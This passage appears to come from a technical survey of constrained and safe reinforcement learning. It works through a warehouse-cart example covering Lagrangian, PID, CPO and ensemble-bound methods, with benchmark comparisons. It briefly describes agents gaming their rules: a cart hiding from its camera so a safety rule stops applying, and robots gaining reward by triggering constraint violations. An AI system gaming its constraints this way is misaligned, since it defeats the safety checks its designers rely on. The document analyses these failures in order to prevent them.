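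The formula defines a violation, but the designers still have to decide how often they will accept one. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) lets them include this in the rule. For example, P≥0.99[G ¬contact] means that the chance of a run without contact is at least 99%. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, work with a part of this logic that allows one probability requirement inside another. With such a rule, designers can limit the risk at every moment as well as the overall risk:

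P≥1[G P≥0.95[G ¬contact]]

This means the cart must never be in a position where the chance of a later contact is above 5%. The cart that crosses on one trip in ten satisfies the simpler 99% rule, since its overall risk per trip is 1%. But each time it enters the zone, its risk rises to 10%, so it breaks the nested rule.

### Whether a single reward can replace a limit

If designers could always find the right reward, they wouldn't need separate constraints. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Szepesvári argued that constrained problems show the limits of this hypothesis.

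The cart illustrates his argument. If the penalty is below 30 per contact, the best policy is to cross on every trip, and if it is above 30, the best policy is to take the detour on every trip. At exactly 30, both routes are worth 6, and so is every mixture of them. The policy that crosses on one trip in ten is then among the best, but so is the one that crosses every time and causes ten times the permitted contacts. No penalty makes the desired mixture the only best policy. Szepesvári compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses at random. Every strategy does equally well against that opponent, so you gain nothing by playing at random yourself, although any other strategy can be exploited if the opponent adapts.

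Later work found similar limits. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) concludes that reward functions that stay fixed over time cannot formulate convex MDPs, a broad class of problems that includes CMDPs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single reward based on the present state and action cannot express most tasks with several objectives or most tasks involving attitudes to risk. The same is true of most "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started.

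In response, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and proves that a single reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

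A constrained objective can violate two of the standard axioms. One is independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A after mixing both with the same third option. Under the cart's limit, the designers prefer always taking the detour to always crossing, because always crossing breaks the limit. If each policy is then mixed with nine parts detour, the first mixture is still the detour and earns 6. The second crosses on one trip in ten, meets the limit and earns 6.3, so the designers now prefer the second.

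The other axiom is continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C should be exactly as good as B. Let A be crossing on one trip in ten, B the detour and C crossing every time. A alone is better than B, but adding any amount of C breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

Both sides agree that a fixed reward can't reproduce these preferences, but they disagree about whether such preferences count as a goal. A defender of the hypothesis could say that it's odd to accept 0.01 contacts per trip and reject 0.0101 however much reward is at stake. That seems a fair criticism if the designers chose the limit as a rough compromise, but not if a regulator or a contract set it. The dispute matters less for a strict prohibition, because any penalty above 30 makes it best for the cart never to cross, provided its estimates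 are correct.

### Errors in the rule itself

Even an agent that follows a rule perfectly can behave badly if the rule is wrong, and designers often leave out a case. The warehouse's LTL rule prohibits entering the zone after the sensors detect someone. If a person steps into the zone while the cart is already inside, the cart can drive on and hit them without breaking the rule. If the rule instead prohibited being inside the zone, the cart would break it as soon as the person appeared, whatever it did next. The designers need a further rule for a cart that is already inside, such as requiring it to stop at once.

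A rule can also measure the wrong thing. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising concrete actions that a program can verify, and warns against penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. In its experiments, training with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task reduced the success rate to zero in every run.

The way training enforces a rule can reward the agent for breaking it. Some methods scale down the agent's reward when it violates a constraint, using a termination probability δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) shows why this fails if the reward includes penalties. Suppose a robot earns 1 for progress but loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. A violation that raises δ to 0.5 changes the total to −1, and one that raises δ to 1 changes it to 0, so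 the robot gains by breaking the constraint. The paper solves this by making every part of the reward zero or positive, so that scaling it down can never benefit the agent.

Exceptions are another weak point. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent games the rules, much as it might exploit a faulty reward. One way to do this is to bring about the conditions under which a rule stops applying. The cart might learn to wait at an angle where its camera can't see anyone, so that the sensors report the zone clear.

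Finally, designers may write rules that the agent can't satisfy together. Suppose the cart must not enter an occupied zone and must not stop in the aisle. If someone is in the zone and a pallet is blocking the detour, every available action breaks a rule. If the rules are written as penalties, the cart breaks whichever rule has the smaller penalty, and the designers may never notice the conflict. Hard constraints at least expose it, because the problem then has no solution. *The Weakest Link* (2026) describes a check based on raising the penalty without limit. If some policy can meet the constraint and still earn a finite return, the best policy meets it with probability 1. If no policy can, every policy's return falls to minus infinity, and the designers have to relax a rule or decide which one takes priority.

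### Inferring the rule from what people do

When nobody has written the rule down, designers can try to infer it from demonstrations. They usually look for reward that people could have earned but didn't. Suppose the warehouse's drivers take the detour even though crossing is worth 3 more, and that without a rule a driver would take the detour only 5% of the time. Without a rule, the probability of three detours in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the designers initially thought there was a 1% chance of a rule that makes drivers always take the detour, they should consider it about 99% likely after seeing those three detours.

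This calculation depends on knowing the drivers' reward. If the floor of the crossing is rough and drivers dislike it, they will take the detour even without a rule, and observing more detours won't show whether they are following a rule or avoiding the floor. The designers would have to ask the drivers, or observe them after someone repairs the floor.

The scope of the rule may also remain unclear. If the zone was busy on every recorded trip, the drivers' behaviour fits both "never cross" and "don't cross when people are there". Some rules don't show up in the recordings because no driver had a reason to break them, but an agent that finds a new way to earn reward may have one. Demonstrators also break rules, and a method that treats every recorded action as permitted will learn their violations as exceptions.

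Exceptions are especially hard to write by hand, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts them from data, as reasons why a rule might not apply in a given context and reasons why it might apply after all. Designers can review these explicit reasons more easily than a neural network's weights, but the data still has to contain the relevant situations.

### Choosing a form

Designers can choose a form by working through these steps:

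1. Write down several short histories and ask the people responsible for safety which ones break the rule. Include awkward cases, such as a person entering the zone while the cart is inside it. If the answer depends on earlier events, write the rule in temporal logic, build its automaton and check that it gives the same answers.

2. Decide whether any violations are acceptable. If not, remove the prohibited action from the agent's list where possible, and otherwise use a limit at every step.

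3. If some violations are acceptable, decide what to count and over what period. Use an expected-cost limit if the total number matters, a probability limit if one violation is as bad as several, and CVaR if the main concern is the worst runs.

4. Use a penalty only if enough extra reward really would justify a violation. Calculate its size from the lowest estimate of harm that the agent might plausibly form. For the cart, an estimated contact rate of 0.02 requires a penalty above 150, even though 30 is the threshold at the true rate.

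5. Check that at least one policy can satisfy all the rules together, then work out what the best such policy would do. For the cart, this calculation reveals the crossing on one trip in ten before training begins, while the designers can still change the limit.

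## Training a policy under a limit on expected cost

If the designers know the transition probabilities, they can exactly compute the best policy that keeps expected cost within the limit. Usually they don't, so the agent has to learn, and its policy may exceed the limit during training. The main training methods differ in how they bring the expected cost back under the limit.

### The exact solution when the model is known

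Altman's exact method is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the restrictions are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are visit counts. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The problem is then:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), with no x(s, a) below zero

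Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The last equation requires the visits to each state to equal the starts in that state plus the arrivals from other states. Dividing x(s, a) in the solution by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s.

Kushwaha and colleagues multiply every x by 1 − γ so that the counts add up to 1. Designers must then multiply the cost limit by 1 − γ too, but the survey's formula omits this step. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 becomes 0.25, and leaving it at 25 would allow 100 times the intended cost.

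For the cart, the programme is to maximise 9x(cross) + 6x(detour), subject to x(cross) + x(detour) = 1 and 0.1x(cross) ≤ 0.01. The second constraint means x(cross) can be at most 0.1, so the best policy is the one from the previous section, which crosses on one trip in ten and earns 6.3 on average.

The geometry of the linear programme explains why the best policy may have to randomise. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the restrictions allow. Without a cost limit, the cart's corners are "always cross" and "always detour". The limit removes "always cross" and adds a corner where the cart crosses one time in ten. In a larger problem, the number of nonzero unknowns at a corner is at most the number of state equations plus the number of cost limits. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one nonzero unknown, so with a single limit, some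 best policy randomises in at most one state.

The solution also shows how much reward a looser limit would add. If the warehouse raised the limit from 0.01 to 0.02, the cart could cross on two trips in ten and earn 6.6. Each extra contact allowed therefore adds 30 in reward.

### The Lagrangian method

A cart that steers by camera has too many states for a linear programme. The usual alternative is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and let training find the weight, λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier. The objective is

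L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (Jc(π) − d)

Training alternates between two updates:

1. With λ fixed, improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using r − λc as the reward.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and set λ ← max(0, λ + K(Jc(π) − d)), where K is a learning rate. This raises the multiplier if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy is below.

If the cart crosses on a share p of its trips, the objective is 6 + 0.01λ + p(3 − 0.1λ). The break-even value of λ is 30, as it was for the fixed penalty in the previous section. The cart does best by crossing on every trip when λ is below 30 and by never crossing when λ is above 30.

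Suppose K = 100, λ starts at 0, and the cart finds the best policy for each λ before the next update. Crossing exceeds the limit by 0.09, so each round of crossing adds 9 to λ, which reaches 36 after four rounds. The cart then switches to the detour, and λ falls by 1 per round. If the cart takes the detour when the routes tie, it doesn't cross again until λ falls to 29. One round of crossing then raises λ to 38, and the cycle repeats every ten rounds.

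Over a full cycle, the cart crosses in one round out of ten, so its average cost is exactly 0.01. But each round's policy either always crosses or never does. If the designers keep only the last policy, it will either cause ten times the permitted contacts or give up all the extra reward, depending on when they stop training. They could instead save all ten policies and pick one at random for each trip.

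Neural network policies change gradually, which makes the swings smoother but doesn't necessarily end them. With very small updates, the cart's crossing rate follows the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring:

p″ = −k (p − 0.1)

The constant k depends on the two learning rates, and p″ is the second derivative of p. The crossing rate oscillates around 0.1 without settling. In many tasks, reward and cost are nonlinear functions of the policy, which damps the oscillation somewhat, but in the cart task both are linear.

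In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Doggo in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Doggo had to reach buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 200 per episode. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier lagged behind the cost because the update rule keeps raising it as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

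A higher K shortened and reduced the swings, but at high values the multiplier fluctuated wildly and the robot earned less reward. Their remedy comes from industrial control, where engineers have long used PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers to hold temperatures and speeds steady. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which is the integral part. The new rule adds two terms:

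λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

- Δ = Jc − d is the present violation. This term raises the multiplier at once, without waiting for violations to add up.
- I is the running sum of Δ, which the rule never lets fall below zero.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. This term can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit.

For the cart, the proportional term adds damping to the spring equation, giving p″ = −k(p − 0.1) − bp′, and the crossing rate p settles at 0.1. This works only if the policy changes gradually. If the cart finds the best policy for each multiplier, it still jumps between always crossing and never crossing.

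In the button task, the proportional term damped the swings at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary Lagrangian method in its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

Both versions are sensitive to the scale of the reward. If all the rewards in the warehouse were ten times larger, the break-even multiplier would be 300, and a learning rate chosen for 30 would change the multiplier too slowly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. In a simple navigation task, learning was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

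Training can also oscillate without a multiplier. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must choose left or right, with a failure state on the left and a goal beyond a second state on the right. It moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and must keep its chance of failure at or below 0.85. Left usually ends the episode sooner, so it earns more. While the agent's policy is to go right, it estimates the risk of going left once at 0.82, which is allowed, so it switches to left. But the risk of going left every time it is in that state is 0.89, so it switches back to right. The estimate for left then returns to 0.82, and the policy alternates forever. This happens because the risk estimate for an action assumes that the agent will follow its present policy afterwards, but choosing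 the action changes that policy.

### Constrained policy optimization

Lagrangian training may produce many policies that break the limit before it finds one that meets it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. Their method, CPO, predicts how a change in the policy will affect its cost and uses that prediction to choose each update.

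The prediction uses the cost advantage Ac(s, a), which is how much more cost the agent expects from taking action a in state s than from following its present policy there. The reward advantage is defined the same way for reward. Each CPO update looks for the policy π with the highest average reward advantage that satisfies two conditions:

Jc(πₖ) + (average of Ac under π) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between π and πₖ ≤ δ

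The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and the policies within δ form the trust region. The algorithm needs this restriction because its prediction averages over the states that the old policy πₖ visited. A very different policy would visit other states, where the prediction could be badly wrong.

Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too much computation, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights and the KL divergence as a quadratic function. After solving this simpler problem, it shortens the step if necessary until the new policy satisfies both conditions on the sampled data. If no policy in the trust region meets the approximate cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows.

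Suppose the cart starts by crossing on half its trips, and δ = 0.01. Its cost is 0.05, five times the limit, and one step can lower the crossing rate only to about 0.43. The cart stays over the limit for six recovery steps before it is close enough to meet the limit in one more update. The seventh update lowers the crossing rate to 0.1, where it stays. Unlike the Lagrangian method, CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, so it has no running sum to cause overshoot.

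Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. The cart makes one decision per trip, so γ is effectively 0 and the extra term disappears. The term can be large for longer tasks. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it equals 1,400ε, so if ε is 0.1, a policy with a limit of 25 could have an expected cost as high as 165. The designers can't easily calculate ε, because it covers every state, including ones the agent has never visited.

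The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The algorithm solves the original update exactly. In practice it solves the simplified version.
- Some policy in the trust region meets the predicted limit. The bound doesn't cover recovery steps.
- The cost advantages and the present policy's cost are correct. In practice the agent estimates them from samples, often with a cost critic, which may be biased.
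- The environment stays the same between collecting the data and using the new policy.
- The limit applies to expected discounted cost. An undiscounted total per episode could exceed it by more.

A stricter version of the update would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was, but its steps would be too small to be practical. Achiam and colleagues instead added to the cost a safety margin equal to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

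In tests of CPO, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training, but its cost spiked before then. Starting that method with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the simplest robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were even harder to set. A four-legged robot running in a circle incurred huge costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

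### Projection and barriers

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduces PCPO, an algorithm that splits each update into two steps. The first step improves reward within a trust region and ignores cost. The second, called projection, moves to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. If the cart already crosses on one trip in ten, the reward step raises the rate to about 0.14 and the projection brings it back to 0.1. From a crossing rate of 0.5, the projection could reach 0.1 in one move, whereas CPO needed seven updates. With a neural network, however, a straight-line estimate of cost may be inaccurate over such a long move.

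Interior-point methods keep the policy away from the limit by adding a barrier to the objective:

maximise J(π) + μ log(d − Jc(π))

As the cost approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. For the cart, the best crossing rate under this objective is 0.1 − μ/3. With μ = 0.03, the cart crosses on 9% of trips and earns 6.27, slightly less than the best possible 6.3. A smaller μ gets closer to the optimum but leaves less room for error in the cost estimate. The logarithm is also undefined for a policy whose cost is at or above the limit, so the cart couldn't start from a crossing rate of 0.5. Stooke and colleagues likewise object that the solutions are suboptimal, the barrier needs tuning, and a randomly initialised agent may not start within the limit.

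*CSPO* describes a 2025 algorithm, C-TRPO, that builds the constraint into the trust region. Its measure of distance between policies depends on the cost limit, which restricts updates near the limit. If the policy exceeds the limit anyway, C-TRPO takes a recovery step, as CPO does.

### Benchmark results

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019. Its robots move around an arena to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur a cost for touching randomly placed hazards. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms performed as well as or better than CPO there, although CPO has a stronger theoretical basis.

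*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots and with tasks that limit a robot's speed. The table compares some of the paper's results. PPO is a widely used training algorithm that ignores cost, and PPO-Lag is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Reward is relative to PPO's, and cost is relative to the limit, so a cost above 1 violates the limit.

| Method | Car reaching goals: reward, cost | Ant with speed limit: reward, cost | Navigation tasks within limit (of 20) | Speed tasks within limit (of 6) |
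|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00, 2.38 | 1.00, 38.33 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.22 | 14 | 5 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0.03, 2.47 | 0.51, 0.41 | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 0.78, 1.63 | 0.52, 0.56 | 8 | 6 |
| PCPO | 0.61, 1.42 | 0.38, 0.41 | 9 | 6 |

The speed limits were much easier to meet than the navigation limits. Not every safe method met them, although Ji and colleagues write that all did. In their figures, for example, a humanoid robot trained with a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm, reached 2.38 times the limit. In navigation, CPO exceeded the limit in 12 of 20 tasks, so its theoretical bound gave little protection in practice.

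A robot can meet the limit without learning to do the task safely. In one task where the Doggo robot had to reach goals, PPO-Lag had zero cost but earned only 5% of PPO's reward, a result that a robot can also get by barely moving.

The PID figures are average costs, so they don't show how much the cost varied during training. They look poor for a method designed to improve safety, but Ji and colleagues found that PID was far above the limit for less of its training than PPO-Lag. CPO also oscillated less than PPO-Lag.

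In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, using a simulator fast enough for them to repeat each experiment with ten random seeds. They trained agents for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, then measured each final policy's average cost over 128 episodes. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. A "win" means the highest reward among the safe policies for one task and level.

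| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 3 | Safe overall | Wins (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 88% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lag | 88% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 100% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

P3O increases a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, and FOCOPS uses a trust region. CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues found that the fixed penalty worked well on the easy tasks but usually failed on the hardest. PPO-Lag, which can adjust its multiplier, stayed within the limit in all of them but usually earned less reward than the best safe policy. Their tests did not include CPO.

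These rankings depend partly on tuning. In one block-pushing task, changing a general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lag, PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. The number of random seeds also matters. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean on either side with three seeds and about 22% with five. *SGPC* uses five seeds in its tests at limits of 25, 15 and 5, so small differences between methods there could be due to chance.

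*SteinGate* (2026) reports that the Lagrangian methods did much worse, with costs that stayed above the limit for long periods during training. The paper proposes a rival algorithm, and its tasks and settings differ from those in *CRAX*. PPO-Lag met 96% of the limits in one benchmark, but a designer can't assume from this that it will meet a limit on a new task.

In five of Tomilin and colleagues' eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from camera images, not even PPO without a cost limit. In the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward and met the limit less reliably than they did with direct sensor readings.

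### What convergence does not guarantee

Even a policy that converges perfectly can exceed the cost limit while it is learning. In the Lagrangian example, the cart crossed on every trip for four rounds before the multiplier passed 30. If each round had 1,000 trips, that is about 400 contacts, where the limit allows 40. A score for the final policy leaves out these contacts, so Stooke and colleagues also added up the violations over the whole of training. Designers who train outside a simulator need a similar figure.

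The cost of a single episode can also be far higher than the average. *Saute RL* measured the cost of each episode while a simulated car learned to reach goals. With CPO, the mean cost was about 17, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 73. PID had a lower mean, about 14, but its worst 1% had costs of at least 83. The paper's own method tracks how much of its cost budget the agent has left in each episode, and it kept the cost at zero in at least 99% of episodes. In *CRAX*, however, a PPO version of the method met even the average limit in only 25% of cases.

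Finally, the agent learns to meet the limit only under the conditions in which it trains. Suppose the cart has learned to cross on one trip in ten. The warehouse then hires more staff, which doubles the chance of contact per crossing to 0.2. The same policy now causes 0.02 contacts per trip, twice the limit. If training has ended, nothing corrects the policy. If the multiplier is still updating, it rises only after the extra contacts have begun.

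## Using upper bounds on cost while the agent learns

The training methods in the previous section correct a policy when its expected cost exceeds the limit. This works only if the estimate of that cost is right. Agents that use neural networks often get the estimate from a cost critic, which tends to underestimate the cost of exactly the actions the agent goes on to choose. One remedy is to compare the limit with an upper bound that the true cost is unlikely to exceed.

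### Why cost estimates come out too low

Cost estimates suffer from maximisation bias in reverse, because an agent that is trying to reduce cost favours the actions with the lowest estimates. If each cost estimate Q̂c(a) equals the true cost plus an error that averages zero, then

E[min Q̂c(a)] ≤ min Qc(a)

Suppose the work zone has three lanes, each with a true contact rate of 0.1 per crossing, and the cart tries each lane ten times. The lowest of the three observed rates averages about 0.03 and has a 72% chance of being zero. The cart would pick that lane and, on average, expect less than a third of the contacts it will cause.

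Some algorithms train the critic to estimate the cost of following the current policy, without taking a minimum. The bias still arises, because each update that reduces cost moves the policy towards actions with low estimates.

Errors in cost also do more damage than errors in reward. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, but cost estimates have to be accurate enough to compare with a fixed limit. For example, the cart that learned mostly from night trips estimates the contact rate at 0.02. It correctly ranks crossing as riskier than the detour, but it also calculates that crossing on half its trips causes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 contacts per trip, which is within the limit. The true figure is 0.05 contacts per trip, five times the limit.

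With the Lagrangian method, underestimating the cost can move the multiplier in the wrong direction. If the same cart crosses on 40% of its trips, its estimated cost is 0.008 and the method lowers the multiplier, when it should raise it because the true cost is 0.04. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the cost is near the limit, even a small error can reverse the update.

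The cart could avoid this by counting contacts on real trips, but it would need new trips for every new policy. Wu and colleagues study off-policy methods, which save trips by reusing data from older policies. The critic then has to estimate the cost of a policy that didn't produce the data, which makes its errors larger.

Two groups have measured the bias. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues tested the critics of CPO and the PID-Lagrangian method by comparing their estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently and substantially too low during training, across several simulated tasks. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test, with 100 episodes per comparison, on SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft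 actor-critic (SAC). In both tasks they show, the critic's estimates were far too low and the policy did poorly at meeting the limit.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the cost estimate in SAC-Lag with a higher one, the policy met the limit more reliably. This is better evidence that low estimates cause violations than the comparisons above, which don't prove it on their own.

Designers who want to repeat the check need enough test episodes for the harm to show up. In Gao and colleagues' tasks, the limit is a total cost of 25 per episode, so costs are frequent. But a cart exactly at its limit of 0.01 contacts per trip will complete 100 trips without a contact 37% of the time.

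### An upper bound from several critics

Wu and colleagues' method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data. The critics have the same design and differ only in their initial weights. For each action, CAL then calculates

upper bound = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

and uses the result wherever the Lagrangian method would use the estimated cost. The idea is that critics agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little, so the bound rises where the agent knows least.

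Suppose five critics estimate the cart's contact rate at 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.021. The table shows the highest crossing rate that appears to meet the limit, and what then happens:

| k | Upper bound on contacts per crossing | Share of trips that cross | True contacts per trip | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.05 | 7.50 |
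| 2 | 0.062 | 16% | 0.016 | 6.48 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 9.6% | 0.0096 | 6.29 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 4.4% | 0.0044 | 6.13 |

With k = 2 the cart still exceeds the limit, and with k = 10 it gives up more than half of the 0.3 in extra reward that the limit allows. The best k is just under 4, but the designers can't calculate it without knowing the true contact rate.

The second part of CAL is an older technique from optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian. It adds a squared term to the objective:

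J(π) − λ(U − d) − (w/2)(U − d)²

U is the upper bound on the policy's cost, and w is a constant the designers choose. If U is far enough below the limit d that w(d − U) is at least λ, the objective is the reward J(π) alone.

The squared term stops the cart from jumping between always crossing and never crossing. At λ = 30, crossing on one trip in ten is now the only best policy. If the cart knows the true contact rate and w = 1,000, the best crossing rate is 0.1 + (30 − λ)/100, so the cart starts at 40% when λ is 0. With K = 100 as before, each update closes a tenth of the gap between λ and 30. The crossing rate falls without oscillating and is within a percentage point of 10% after 33 updates.

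The cart still breaks the limit while the multiplier is rising. The multiplier grows only as violations add up, so with K = 100, the violations must sum to 0.3 for it to rise from 0 to 30. At 1,000 trips per update, that is 300 contacts more than the limit allows.

The two parts of CAL support each other. A policy that stops oscillating collects more data on its own behaviour, so the critics' estimates move closer together and the bound falls towards the true cost. The agent can then incur costs closer to its limit. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations than the upper bound alone with a much larger k.

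In several tasks, a larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a k reduced the reward. With k = 0, violations were much more common, and in two navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Setting w to zero caused severe oscillation, while a very large w slowed the improvement in reward. CAL did better than three other off-policy methods on every task when data was limited. It also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples.

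Wu and colleagues then tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids on behalf of advertisers and must meet each one's target return on investment. The platform updated the policy once a week for four weeks, during which 47,244 advertisers generated 204.8 million bidding records. In the fourth week, CAL had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four rival methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them. This is a clear improvement, but the violation rate would still be far too high for a strict prohibition.

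### Remembering where harm happened

An ensemble raises the cost estimate wherever its critics disagree, including in harmless places that the agent has rarely visited. Gao and colleagues' method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), raises it near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. It works as follows:

1. Store the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, after compressing each one to a shorter list of numbers.
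2. For each new state, find the ten nearest stored states and calculate an extra cost, m = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), where ξ = 0.001.
3. Train the cost critic on the target c + βm + γ · (expected cost estimate for the next state and action), where β sets the weight of the extra cost.
4. Compare the critic's estimates with the discounted cost of recent runs. Raise β if the estimates are too low and lower it if they are too high. A further factor shrinks β over time, so that the extra cost fades out.

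A stored state identical to the current state adds 1 to the sum in step 2, but a stored state 0.1 away adds only 0.09. The extra cost therefore applies mainly to close matches.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds. MICE had far fewer violations than the comparison methods and earned similar or higher reward. In the speed tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The critic's error moved close to zero.

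One test replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to check whether any increase in the cost estimate would have worked as well. All three constants reduced the reward, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. So it seems to matter more where the method raises the estimate than how much it raises it.

The guarantees proved for MICE are weaker than these results. Its bound on the cost after an update is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the extra cost. As the previous section showed, CPO's bound can be many times the limit when γ is 0.99, and the subtracted term shrinks as β does. Gao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true costs, but only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

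MICE also gives the agent no warning of a harm that hasn't happened yet. A cart that has not yet touched anyone has an empty memory, however often it has crossed. For uses such as driving, where sampling unsafe states would be too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

### Pessimism when the agent learns from a fixed log

Methods for learning from a fixed log often use pessimistic estimates for actions that the log doesn't cover. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for both reward and cost. The method first scores each recorded action by the worst discounted cost in the steps that follow it, so that an action counts as dangerous even if the harm comes later. A generative model then produces more actions, some like those in the log and some altered, and a classifier identifies those that are unsafe or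 unlike anything recorded. Training raises the cost estimates and lowers the reward estimates for these actions.

Pessimistic critics would help the warehouse cart that learned from a year of detours, because they would estimate a high cost for crossing, which is unfamiliar. For the same reason, they would estimate a high cost for a newly built aisle that is safe, so the cart would avoid it until someone added examples to the log.

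Another way to be cautious is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the log. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to imitate that behaviour and penalise the new policy's KL divergence from it. They combine this with a pessimistic cost critic. If the drivers in the log never crossed, any policy that crosses has an infinite KL divergence from theirs, so a strict limit on the divergence rules out crossing.

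Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on the new policy's cost:

cost of the new policy ≤ cost of the logged behaviour + (c_max + γε) √(2D) / (1 − γ)²

Here c_max is the highest cost of a single step, D limits the KL divergence, and ε is the largest average cost advantage, over all states, of the logged behaviour relative to the new policy. They take the bound to mean that a policy close enough to the logged behaviour is at least as safe. But with γ = 0.99, D = 0.01 and c_max = 1, the added term is about 1,400 even if ε is zero, while the discounted total cost can never exceed 100. Reducing the added term to 10 would require a D of about 0.0000005. Designers can therefore learn almost nothing from the bound about long tasks, although the policy may still behave well in practice.

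### Why the spread of an ensemble is not a proven bound

In CAL, the "upper confidence bound" is the mean plus k standard deviations. In statistics, such a bound has a stated chance of being wrong, such as 5%. The CAL formula has no such figure, because designers choose k by seeing what works.

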